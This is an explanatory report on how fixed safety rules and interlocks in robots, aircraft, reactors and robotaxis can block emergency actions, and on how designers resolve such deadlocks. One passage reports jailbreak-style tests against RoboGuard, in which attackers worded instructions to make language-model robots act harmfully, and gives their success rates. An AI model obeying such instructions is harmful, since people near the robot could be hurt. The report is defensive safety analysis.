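# Fixed safety rules and AI decisions in physical systems: how conflicts block emergency action, and how designers resolve them

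## How fixed safety rules and AI decisions meet in one machine

Many robots, driverless vehicles and automated buildings combine an AI system with fixed rules. The AI system interprets sensor data and chooses the next action. The rules are constraints that people set in advance and that the AI system cannot change while it runs. Most of them are sensible. For example, a front door should stay locked at night, and a factory arm should halt when a worker steps within reach. In rare cases, however, a rule forbids the one action that would end an emergency, or several sensible rules together leave the machine with no useful action it is allowed to take.

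*Rules Aren't Enough Once an AI Is in the Loop*, by the software developer Giuliani, describes a hypothetical case of this kind in a private home. An elderly resident falls in the bedroom at 03:00, and a camera picks up the fall. In response, the AI system draws up an emergency plan, which includes unlocking the front door so that paramedics can get in. But three months earlier, somebody added a rule never to unlock the door after midnight. The rule overrides the plan, so the door stays locked and the paramedics cannot enter. Giuliani uses the story to introduce permission software with an exception for emergencies. The case is useful here because it is simple enough to analyze and no component malfunctions.

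### From the camera to the bolt

The unlocking command begins with perception, the layer that turns camera images into a description of the scene, in this case a person on the floor who is not getting up. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) assigns this work to a perception module, which also checks that sensor data is plausible before passing it on. Next comes the AI policy. In robotics, a policy is the learned or model-driven mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Here the policy maps "person on the floor" to a plan that includes opening the door.

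The AI policy's plan passes through a layer that can block it before it reaches the lock. Two common types of this layer are interlocks and safety filters. An interlock is hardware or software that prevents an action until stated conditions hold, such as the one that keeps a washing machine's door shut until the drum stops. The midnight rule works the same way, with the hour of the day as its condition. A safety filter has a wider role. It checks each proposed action and passes, alters or rejects it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the typical filter into a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a mechanism that decides when and how to apply the fallback. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines a safety filter as intervening only when the proposed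 action would jeopardise safety.

The last component is the actuator, in this case the motor that draws the bolt. It carries out any command it receives, but it receives none at 03:00.

Larger robots may have more than one checkpoint. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a decision gate, which screens whole plans for bad judgement, followed by an action gate, which limits individual motor commands to keep the robot within physical bounds. For example, the decision gate would enforce a ban on unlocking at night, while the action gate would cap an arm's speed. Every command has to pass both gates, and the AI system cannot bypass either.

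### Why the rules stay outside the AI

Engineers keep a separate safety layer, rather than relying only on training the AI system to behave safely, for two reasons. The older reason is that they can check the layer. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) compares the filter to someone who can overrule a student driver. That person only has to prevent a crash, not drive well, and a mechanism with such a narrow task is generally easier to design than one that must also do the job. Policies built on large neural networks are harder to check. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), current tools cannot formally verify such a policy from end to end, because it entangles the safety-critical decision with enormous vision and language modules. The system described there therefore leaves the final choice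 of action to a separate module that uses a short list of physical measurements, such as distances to obstacles, and a compact summary of the scene and the task. According to Sifakis, safety-critical tasks require failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, which he considers impossible to reach with AI components at present.

The other reason is that a separate layer still works when the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that training can make a model's typical behaviour safer, but they object that the model can still fail in a situation unlike its training data, and that if safety depends on the model alone, nothing stops the mistake from reaching the motors. They want the outer layer to share neither parameters nor training objectives with the AI system it supervises, so that one error does not disable both. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this idea to the Simplex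 architecture, which predates modern AI and lets a thoroughly verified controller override a faster or more capable one that has not been verified to the same standard.

There is some experimental support. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning and control, reports tests of RoboGuard, which screens the plans of robots run by language models. Attackers who worded their instructions to provoke harmful actions succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. Those who adapted their method to RoboGuard succeeded 2.5% to 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard is not a purely fixed layer, since one of its two stages is itself a language model, shielded from the user's instructions. It works only while its rules are complete and its description of the scene is accurate.

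That last condition points to a drawback of separation. Anyone can verify the midnight rule because it depends only on the clock, but for the same reason it takes no account of the fall. A rule that also used camera images and estimates of medical need would have opened the door, but it would have inherited the uncertainties of the AI system it was supposed to restrain. Kim and colleagues make a similar point, that a filter built to prevent collisions cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Such a filter also cannot detect when breaking its own limit would save a life.

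### What remains when every rule applies

The effect of several rules at once is easiest to see with sets. Take everything the machine could physically do in its present situation, including nothing. Each rule picks out a permitted set, the actions that comply with it. Sifakis describes norms as determining which actions are permitted, required or prohibited, and all three fit this scheme: a prohibition removes an action from the set, while a requirement removes everything except the required action. With rules 1 to *n*, and *P*ᵢ for the permitted set of rule *i*, the system may act only in the intersection

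*P* = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ.

Let *E* be the set of emergency actions, those that would end or reduce an existing danger. A deadlock is a state in which the machine is able to take at least one action in *E*, but *P* ∩ *E* is empty, so the system stops, stalls or waits. Suppose the ambulance is already on its way and the house has four options: switch on the lights, sound an alarm, unlock the door or do nothing. The midnight rule permits all of them except unlocking the door, the only action that would get the paramedics to the patient.

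An extra rule can shrink *P* or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Designers who add a precaution after every incident therefore narrow the range of actions available in an emergency, often without noticing. Kim and colleagues observe the same effect between their two gates. If each gate independently applies its strictest criterion, the restrictions add up until the robot has no feasible behaviour left.

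Uncertainty further narrows the range of admissible plans. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph, also called *Physical AI* (2026), gives a version of the condition for machines that cannot be sure of their surroundings. A plan is admissible only if the probability that it satisfies all constraints together throughout the planning period is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designers will tolerate. Poor visibility alone can therefore rule out every useful plan, even when the rules are compatible.

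A rule in ordinary language has to be translated into a permitted set before a machine can apply it, and the translation can be stricter than the rule's author intended. Gao and colleagues give an example from RoboGuard in which a person occupies a patch of ground. The checker turns "do not harm anyone" into a ban on entering that patch, and it rejects a plan to go there and explore. If the person were lying injured, the same ban would presumably block a plan to go there and help.

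### Four forms of deadlock

A contradiction is the most extreme form, because *P* itself is empty. Giuliani gives the example of a factory with one rule that shuts down a production line when the temperature passes a threshold and another that forbids shutdowns during shift handovers. If the line overheats during a handover, either running or stopping it breaks a rule. Whether it runs or stops may depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the software evaluates the rules.

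With a forbidden remedy, the rules are consistent and *P* contains many actions, but none that helps. The 03:00 door is one example. Another, also from Giuliani, is a hospital that locks all its doors at 22:00 and so blocks a crash cart, the trolley that carries resuscitation equipment, on its way between floors. This form is harder to find in advance than a contradiction, because both buildings would pass a check for consistency alone.

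The way a filter corrects commands can cause a stall. For example, two robots approach each other, each filter trims its robot's motion to avoid a collision, and both robots stop before reaching their goals. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that two robots stalled under one such filter end up exactly the minimum safe distance apart. The proof assumes that permitted commands still exist. *P* may therefore still contain a way out, but the filter does not reach it because it only adjusts what the robot was already trying to do. In other cases *P* is empty, which *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) finds often happens when robots meet in tight spots such as doorways. That paper counts a robot as deadlocked when its command stays at zero for some time, typically a few seconds, and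 it has not reached its goal.

A confirmation request can also block emergency action if nobody answers it. Many systems hold a risky action until a person approves it, and Giuliani's software includes this option. If the 03:00 rule were changed to "ask the resident before unlocking at night", the request would go to the person on the bedroom floor, and the door would stay locked until somebody answered. Gao and colleagues therefore want a limit on how long a handover to a human can take, and a safe way for the robot to wait if the delay could outlast its safety margin. They add that an alert alone does not establish safety.

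### When the system never saw the emergency

In all four forms, the system has recognised the danger. If the camera had mistaken the fallen resident for a heap of bedding, the door would also have stayed locked and the paramedics would never have set out, but the cause would have been a perception failure rather than a rule. The Shanghai monograph separates three things a machine needs before it can deal with a hazard: detection of the danger, the means to intervene, and the authority to act. A robot may identify a hot or heavy object but lack the heat protection or lifting capacity to remove it. In a deadlock, the machine has detected the danger and has the means to intervene, but lacks the authority to act.

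These failures need different repairs. If a rule keeps a door shut, designers may need to relax the rule, whereas a system that did not notice a fall may need a better camera. Investigators can often tell the cases apart from the machine's logs. If the AI system proposed the emergency action and a later layer rejected it, the failure was a deadlock. If the logs show no proposal, the fault lies earlier, in perception or in the AI policy.

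Some incidents will be mixed. Gao and colleagues note that an outdated estimate of the surroundings can mislead both the planner and the filter that supervises it, so the filter may block a harmless action because of an obstacle that has since moved away. The reverse error is a false emergency, which a system infers or someone reports when none exists. If the "fall" had been a coat sliding off a chair, the midnight rule would have prevented the house from being left open at three in the morning. The rule responds the same way to a real fall and a false one, and the lock cannot tell them apart.

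### Why machines stop, and when stopping does harm

When no permitted action remains, or the filter cannot find one, most machines stop. A stationary machine starts no new collisions, and it can stop without understanding the task that has gone wrong. In one set of trials in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a robot arm under an AI policy left its safe region in 83 of 180 runs with a fault when nothing intervened. The protective stop tested there sets the motion command to zero at the alarm and locks the joints with brakes, so the robot abandons its task.

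In an automated vehicle, such a response aims for a "minimal risk condition", the stable state, usually a stop, that the vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue. The risk is minimal rather than zero because, for example, other vehicles can hit one that has stopped in a traffic lane.

Industrial practice also distinguishes between ways of stopping, and Gao and colleagues summarise the categories in IEC 60204-1, a machinery standard. Category 0 cuts the power at once and lets the machine come to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 brings it to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while category 2 halts it and keeps the power on. An emergency stop must generally be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill.

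That exception exists because some machines need power to stay safe. A legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. According to the Shanghai monograph, cutting power to the joints can topple a balancing humanoid or make a robot arm drop its load, so such machines may first have to put the load down or reach a stable posture. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the robot's plan, so it halts, still holding the pan, while the child keeps approaching. They propose that the robot instead keep moving, more slowly and by another route, with a clearance of 1.0 metre rather than the 0.3 metres that is enough for an ordinary collision risk.

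In these examples, stopping creates or prolongs a hazard. The door at 03:00 is different because a bolt that does not move endangers nobody directly. The danger existed before the machine did anything, and it continues while the machine stays still. Sifakis distinguishes invariant goals, such as never colliding, which prevent bad outcomes without ensuring progress, from transient goals, such as reaching a destination, which ensure progress without preventing bad outcomes. The locked door satisfies the midnight rule, an invariant goal, all night, but it does not advance the transient goal of getting help to the resident.

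## Accidents in which an interlock blocked the emergency action

Aviation and nuclear power have produced real cases like the hypothetical door at 03:00, and official investigators reconstructed some of them in detail. In these cases, pilots or plant operators chose the action, and a fixed rule in conventional automation blocked or weakened it. Each rule had a good reason behind it and, as far as the investigators could tell, worked as its designers had specified.

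### Warsaw, 1993: spoilers and reversers locked after touchdown

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and struck an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) partly attributes the overrun to the logic that determined whether the aircraft had landed.

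An airliner slows down on the runway using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and cut their lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so an interlock kept both locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Once selected, the ground spoilers extended only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers could deploy only if the shock absorbers on both sides were compressed, whatever the wheel speed.

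Other aircraft had reported wind shear, an abrupt change of wind, on the approach. The crew added about 20 knots to their speed, as the Lufthansa manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. As a result the right gear touched the runway well before the left. The flight recorder gives the sequence on the 2,800-metre runway:

| Time (UTC) | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
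|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Crew selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear touches down and the interlock releases |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Ground spoilers reach full extension |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
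| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 15:34:22 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Aircraft hits the embankment |

The aircraft rolled on one main gear for nine seconds, covering some 755 metres of runway, while the interlock treated it as airborne. The condition was partly circular because ground spoilers put weight on the wheels, but these spoilers could not extend until the wheels carried weight. The aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still held up most of its 59 tonnes. According to the commission, the left shock absorber could compress enough only once the airspeed had fallen to 136 knots.

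The commission lists as a separate finding that the crew could not override the lock in an emergency. The wheel brakes followed a different rule, based on how fast the wheels were spinning. They did not respond when the pilot first tried them, and he asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down. They did have an alternate mode, which the crew could have selected with a switch that also turned off the anti-skid system.

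The delay caused by the interlock may account for most of the overrun, but only because the aircraft had landed so fast and so far down the runway that no margin was left. The commission estimated that, with the delay, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded figures suggests that if it had slowed at its average rollout rate, 0.213 g, from the second the crew selected full reverse, it would have stopped between about 2,800 and 2,900 metres from the start of the runway, which is around the runway's end or just short of the embankment. That is probably optimistic, since lightly loaded wheels grip badly on a wet surface.

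The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the operating limit of 10, and the pilots did not react to cockpit displays that showed it. They had switched off the weather radar. Water on the runway and three worn tyres contributed to aquaplaning, in which a film of water lifts the tyres off the surface. The operations manual did not explain how to calculate the longer landing distance at the higher speed, and the wind data in the control tower were out of date. The commission considered that the crew could and should have abandoned the landing and climbed away for another attempt (a go-around). The interlock blocked two ways of stopping but did not block a go-around, so the case became a deadlock only once the crew had committed to stopping on that runway.

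The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency mode in which spoilers and reversers would work regardless of the landing logic. The change that regulators later made compulsory was narrower. In August 1996 the French civil aviation authority (DGAC) issued *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), which gave operators 12 months to activate a function already described in an Airbus service bulletin. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed with *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998). With the function active, the ground spoilers extend partially when only one main gear has compressed. The loss of lift helps the other gear settle, which meets the condition for full extension. Neither directive mentions Warsaw, but both cite the risk of delayed braking in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways (those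 covered with water, snow or the like).

This repair kept the interlock and corrected its condition. Neither gear is compressed in flight, so the interlock still prevented deployment in the air. The repair was also cheap, at an estimated 17 hours of work and $1,020 per aircraft for the 132 US-registered aircraft affected. An emergency override would have covered more situations, including unforeseen ones, but it would also have let crews deploy the devices in flight by mistake.

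### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1, 2011: a power loss that triggered the response to a broken pipe

Unlike the landing logic in Warsaw, which had working sensors, the interlock at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station acted because its detection circuit had lost power.

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which could cool the reactor without pumps after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes inside a large water tank, condensed and ran back to the reactor. Each condenser could work for about six hours before its tank needed refilling. If a pipe broke outside the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor, radioactive steam would escape. Each condenser therefore had four isolation valves, two inside the vessel and two outside, and a rule closed them all if a pipe broke.

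*IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government's investigation from the Cabinet Secretariat, gives the details. (TEPCO ran the plant.) Sensors compared the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a bend in the pipe. A break would make steam rush through the bend, and when the outer pressure exceeded three times the inner, the detection circuit cut its own direct current, which signalled the valves to close. Any other loss of that current, such as from a flat battery, sent the same signal. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because a detector that stops working triggers the protective action. The closing signal also blocked the circuit that would otherwise have opened the valves when reactor pressure rose, and it lasted until an operator pressed a reset button.

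An earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 and cut the plant's external power supply. Alarms for a broken main steam pipe sounded around 14:47, according to a chronology from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Japan's nuclear regulator later attributed these false alarms to the power loss. The power loss also caused the main steam valves to close by 14:48, which cut the reactor off from its normal cooling. Pressure rose, and at 14:52 both isolation condensers started automatically, as intended.

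The operators at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 shut down both isolation condensers at 15:03. According to government investigators, they did this because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55 °C per hour that the plant's safety regulations allowed. After that, the operators used only condenser A, switching it on and off three times with a single valve on its return line. The tsunami flooded the electrical rooms soon after 15:35. Unit 1 had lost AC power by about 15:37, and it lost DC power at around the same time. The safety rule for a broken pipe then took effect, although no evidence suggests that any pipe had broken.

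The valves needed electricity to close as well as to open, and closing fully took 20 to 30 seconds. The outer valves had direct-current motors. The inner valves had alternating-current motors, which better withstood the heat and pressure inside the containment vessel. Because the power supplies were in different places, they did not all fail at once, and some valves probably closed completely while others stopped partway. Once the alternating current was gone, nobody could move the inner valves from the control room, and their handwheels were inside the containment vessel.

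Investigators still disagree about the final position of the inner valves. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the isolation valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work afterwards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) concluded that one outer valve on each condenser had closed but that the inner valves of condenser B had stayed open. It could not determine the position of condenser A's inner valves. A separate investigation for the Japanese parliament rejected the theory that the closing signal had disabled them. The water level in condenser A's tank shows more clearly that the condenser did not cool the reactor for long, because far too little water had boiled away. In October 2011, the tank was still about 65% full, compared with a normal level of about 80%, although nobody had refilled it.

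The blocked action was to resume cooling, and for several hours the people in charge did not know it was blocked. The power loss had also turned off the indicator lamps. Nobody on the shift had seen the condensers operate before that day, and neither the operators nor staff at the site's emergency centre thought of the closing signal when the power failed. At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that a valve that should have been open was shut. The operators now suspected the cause and opened the two outer valves of condenser A. They saw only a little steam, feared that the tank was running dry and that the pipes might burst, and closed the return valve at 18:25. They opened it again at about 21:30. Throughout the evening, staff at the emergency centre believed the condenser was working and worried more about Unit 2.

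*Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, a book chapter on the disaster, calls the design "fail-dangerous" in this situation. The description is fair, but the interlock was only one of several causes. The return valve was probably already shut when the power failed, because the operators had just closed it during routine pressure control. The flood would then have prevented them from reopening it remotely for some time, regardless of the pipe-break logic. That logic made matters worse by closing more valves, some of them out of reach, which the operators did not expect. By the evening, according to the Cabinet Secretariat chapter, the operators' actions with the condenser had hardly any effect on the reactor's final state.

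Unit 1 never ran again, so its valve logic has no repaired version to compare with the Airbus modification. The designers had assumed that closed was the safe position, which is true if a pipe has burst but not if the reactor has no other cooling. The same signal indicated both a broken pipe and a dead circuit, and a dead circuit was most likely in the kind of disaster in which the plant would need the condenser.

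### The Hudson River, 2009: software that weakened the pilot's command

The interlocks in Warsaw and Fukushima either allowed an action or blocked it. On US Airways flight 1549, another A320, software altered the pilot's command, as the safety filters in robots do. On 15 January 2009 the aircraft flew into a flock of geese, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River beside New York. All 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*, in 2010.

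The captain pulled his sidestick back to flare, which means raising the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. By then the aircraft was flying slowly and at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's flight-control software therefore has a mode called alpha protection, which activates at a high angle of attack and limits how far the pilot can increase it.

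*Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes the investigators' performance study on the last seven seconds. The nose rose from 9.5° to 11° above the horizon and then sank back to 9.5°, although the sidestick was fully back for the last two seconds. According to the study, a damping term in the software held the nose down by weakening the response to the captain's increasing pull below 100 feet. The term is active only in alpha-protection mode and suppresses a slow oscillation in which an aircraft alternately climbs and descends. The stall limit itself was not the cause, because the angle of attack was still below the maximum the software allowed. The aircraft hit the water at 125 knots, descending at 750 feet per minute (3.8 metres per second).

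Contributors to the thread question why the damping should apply so close to the ground. The objection has some force, because an oscillation of this kind lasts tens of seconds and the flight had only a few seconds left. But an aircraft without engine power is in danger of stalling, and a stall just above the river could have been much worse than a hard touchdown. Alpha protection let the captain pull the stick all the way back with little risk of a stall. The same software mode provided the protection and the damping, so switching it off would have removed both.

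Official descriptions of the effect differ in strength. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an FAA account of the accident, states that alpha protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB found, more cautiously, that the software may attenuate sidestick inputs in this mode, and that pilots would understand the aircraft's response better if their training covered this. In its corresponding recommendation, A-10-74, the NTSB asked for such training at airlines that fly Airbus aircraft, but not for a change to the software.

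Training is a weaker remedy than the one adopted for the spoilers, because a pilot who knows about the limit still cannot exceed it. But a pilot who expects a weak response near the ground can try to arrive with more speed, which leaves more room to raise the nose. Similarly, if the operators at Fukushima had known about the rule, they might have looked for another source of cooling sooner.

### Therac-25: overdoses after designers removed hardware interlocks

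Fewer interlocks would not necessarily make machines safer, despite what these three cases could suggest. The standard counterexample is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. To produce X-rays, it needed to fire a much more intense beam at a foil. The magnets and the foil sat on a rotating turntable. The intense beam was dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position, because it could reach the patient without passing through the foil.

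The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software mainly for the operator's convenience. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the designers of the Therac-25 removed many of the hardware interlocks and gave the software almost complete responsibility for safety. Feitelson's lecture slides, also titled *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, trace the accidents to race conditions in how the program read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed, so it is easy to miss in testing. Without the removed interlocks, the machine had fewer safeguards to keep such a fault from harming a patient.

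The Therac-25's manufacturer later restored independent hardware protection. One correction was a circuit that measured the radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse of high energy and current. Leveson and Turner describe it as in effect a hardware interlock, which protected against many kinds of software error and hardware failure because it worked separately from the program. Hardware backups may lose that independence when software controls them, and Leveson warned in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the backups that remain.

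The Therac-25 circuit and the Fukushima valves both responded to a suspected fault by shutting something off. If a false alarm stopped the Therac-25's beam, the hospital could repeat the interrupted treatment. A false alarm would be more dangerous at Fukushima, where stopping the condenser would leave a hot reactor without cooling. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can't be made safe by turning everything off.

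The flaws in the two machines also arose at different stages of design. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25's coding errors fairly unusual and attribute most computer-related accidents to flawed requirements, such as an omitted condition or a mishandled state of the environment. The A320's landing logic had flawed requirements, since it made no provision for an aircraft rolling on one main gear. So did the Fukushima circuit, even though it was electrical wiring and not a program. Testing such a system against its specification will not reveal the flaw, because the flaw is in the specification.

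### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports show that an interlock can block an emergency action, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of occasions on which the interlock operated, which investigators rarely have. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights in three years, but the commission's report does not indicate on how many of those landings the spoilers were a second or two late without consequence, or how that number compares with the rest of the fleet. The Therac-25 data come closest to giving a rate, with six known accidents among 11 installed machines. However, they count machines rather than treatments, and the accident total omits any overdose that nobody recognised.

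The benefits of interlocks are even harder to count. If a pilot selects reverse thrust too early and the reversers stay locked, the flight lands normally and nobody writes an accident report. An isolation valve that closes on a burst pipe also goes unreported, unless the leak is serious for other reasons. Accident archives therefore contain interlocks' failures but few of their successes. Anyone who judged interlocks only by cases like Warsaw would remove too many of them, which can lead to accidents like the Therac-25's radiation overdoses.

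The record of a single accident can also be incomplete. No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so there is only partial information about how the manufacturer developed and checked the software. After the Fukushima accident, the Nuclear Regulation Authority requested the parliamentary investigators' interviews with the operators, but the parliamentary library refused to release them. The data from Warsaw were excellent, but a tailwind, excess speed, standing water and a late touchdown contributed along with the interlock, and their effects cannot be separated using one accident. The stopping-distance estimate above also depends on how well the tyres would have gripped.

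None of these systems contained a modern AI policy. In Warsaw, at Fukushima and on the Hudson, trained people requested the blocked action, and their requests were broadly right. This is partly a selection effect, because a blocked command attracts criticism only when it would have helped. A learned policy may misjudge its situation more often than an airline pilot does, or in different ways, and an interlock becomes more useful the more often the policy is wrong. The policy might also react differently to a refusal, by repeating the command or by finding an alternative such as the go-around. The accident reports contain no evidence on either point. That evidence has to come from machines that do carry an AI policy, such as automated vehicles.

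## Robotaxis that stop or wait in an emergency

Robotaxis carry passengers on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat. They combine an AI policy with fixed rules. Waymo dominates the business in the United States. Robotaxis have repeatedly obstructed emergency services by stopping or waiting, and some have kept driving when they should have stopped. A fixed rule explains some of these incidents. In others, the car misread the scene, and in several the cause is unknown.

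### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and tow trucks spent hours removing cars.

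Three days later, Waymo explained what had happened in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, so it stops and then takes its turn. Occasionally, the car asks for a confirmation check before it crosses. The request goes to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives the car guidance or confirmation but does not steer it. According to Axios, that person sends a signal about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds by itself.

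This arrangement had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Meanwhile, city officials were urging residents to leave the streets to first responders. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in batches. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

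The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, reports that Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the disruption. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie called the chief executive after hearing that Waymo cars were blocking some emergency vehicles. A press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, puts the number of stalled vehicles at about 1,500. That is more than the number of cars in the San Francisco fleet, so the figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

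According to Waymo, a fixed rule caused the stalls. The cars recognised the dark signals and could cross them, as they did thousands of times, but some needed confirmation before proceeding and were deadlocked when nobody responded.

Other explanations circulated before Waymo published its own. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, and several experts told Axios that the cars might have lost contact with their remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possibilities, all of which he labelled speculation. The first was this loss of contact. The second was that the assistants might have reached the cars, but the cars rejected every action they recommended. The third was that Waymo might have had poor methods for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity, which could lengthen delays more than a staff shortage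 alone would. Waymo's description of a backlog fits the third possibility best, but it does not rule out lost connections in some parts of the city.

Smith also objects to where the cars waited. He wants SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, to set minimum requirements for a "minimal risk condition". A level 4 system must reach such a condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. In his view, a car that stops in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Where the car waits matters in practice because stopping in an intersection, unlike stopping at the kerb, may delay an ambulance as well as the car's passenger.

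Instead of adding a rule, Waymo committed to adapting the confirmation checks to the current size of its fleet. It had introduced them "out of an abundance of caution" when the fleet was small. A software update gives the cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. Presumably, a known outage makes a dark signal less suspicious. Waymo did not specify whether its cars would stop requesting confirmation at such signals or request it less often.

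### How a harmless check can stop half a fleet

The calculation below illustrates why a check that worked in minor outages could fail in a large one. All its figures are invented, because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or assistants.

Suppose a city has 600 robotaxis and 10 remote assistants, each of whom needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every five hours, so the fleet sends two a minute and hardly any car has to wait.

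When the power fails, each moving car meets a dark signal every three minutes and requests confirmation at one signal in five, or once every 15 minutes. With all 600 cars moving, they send 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the assistants can answer.

The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let *N* be the number of cars, *W* the number waiting, *r* the requests per minute from each moving car and *C* the number of requests the assistants can answer per minute. The queue levels off when new requests match answers:

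*r*(*N* − *W*) = *C*, so *W* = *N* − *C*/*r*.

Here *N* = 600, *C* = 20 and *r* = 1/15, so *W* = 300 and half the fleet is stopped at any moment. The assistants clear 20 requests a minute, so each car waits about 15 minutes for a check that takes 30 seconds. The queue grows to about 190 cars in the first 15 minutes and about 260 in half an hour.

Staffing that assumes cars will need help at different times becomes inadequate when a single event makes them all need it at once. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this problem, because the car would pause for half a minute and drive on.

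The same model allows a rough comparison of remedies:

| Change | Result in the illustrative model |
|---|---|
| None | About 300 of 600 cars waiting, 15 minutes each |
| 20 assistants instead of 10 | Capacity just matches demand, so queues stay short on average but have no margin |
| Request at one dark signal in 20 instead of one in five | 10 requests a minute, half of capacity, with almost no waiting |
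| Car proceeds as at a four-way stop if nobody answers within a minute | At most about 38 cars waiting, but nearly half of the requests go unanswered |

Waymo's update appears closest to the approach of reducing the number of requests. A time limit would also have kept most cars moving, but many would have crossed without the check during the event that prompted it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the assistants' answers prevent a mistake, which Waymo has not disclosed.

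A real jam could be worse than the modeled one. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the car behind would have achieved nothing until the car in front moved. Clearing such a jam means answering requests in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. But cars stuck in ordinary traffic reach fewer dark signals and send fewer requests, which would reduce the load somewhat.

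### Routines that did harm by acting

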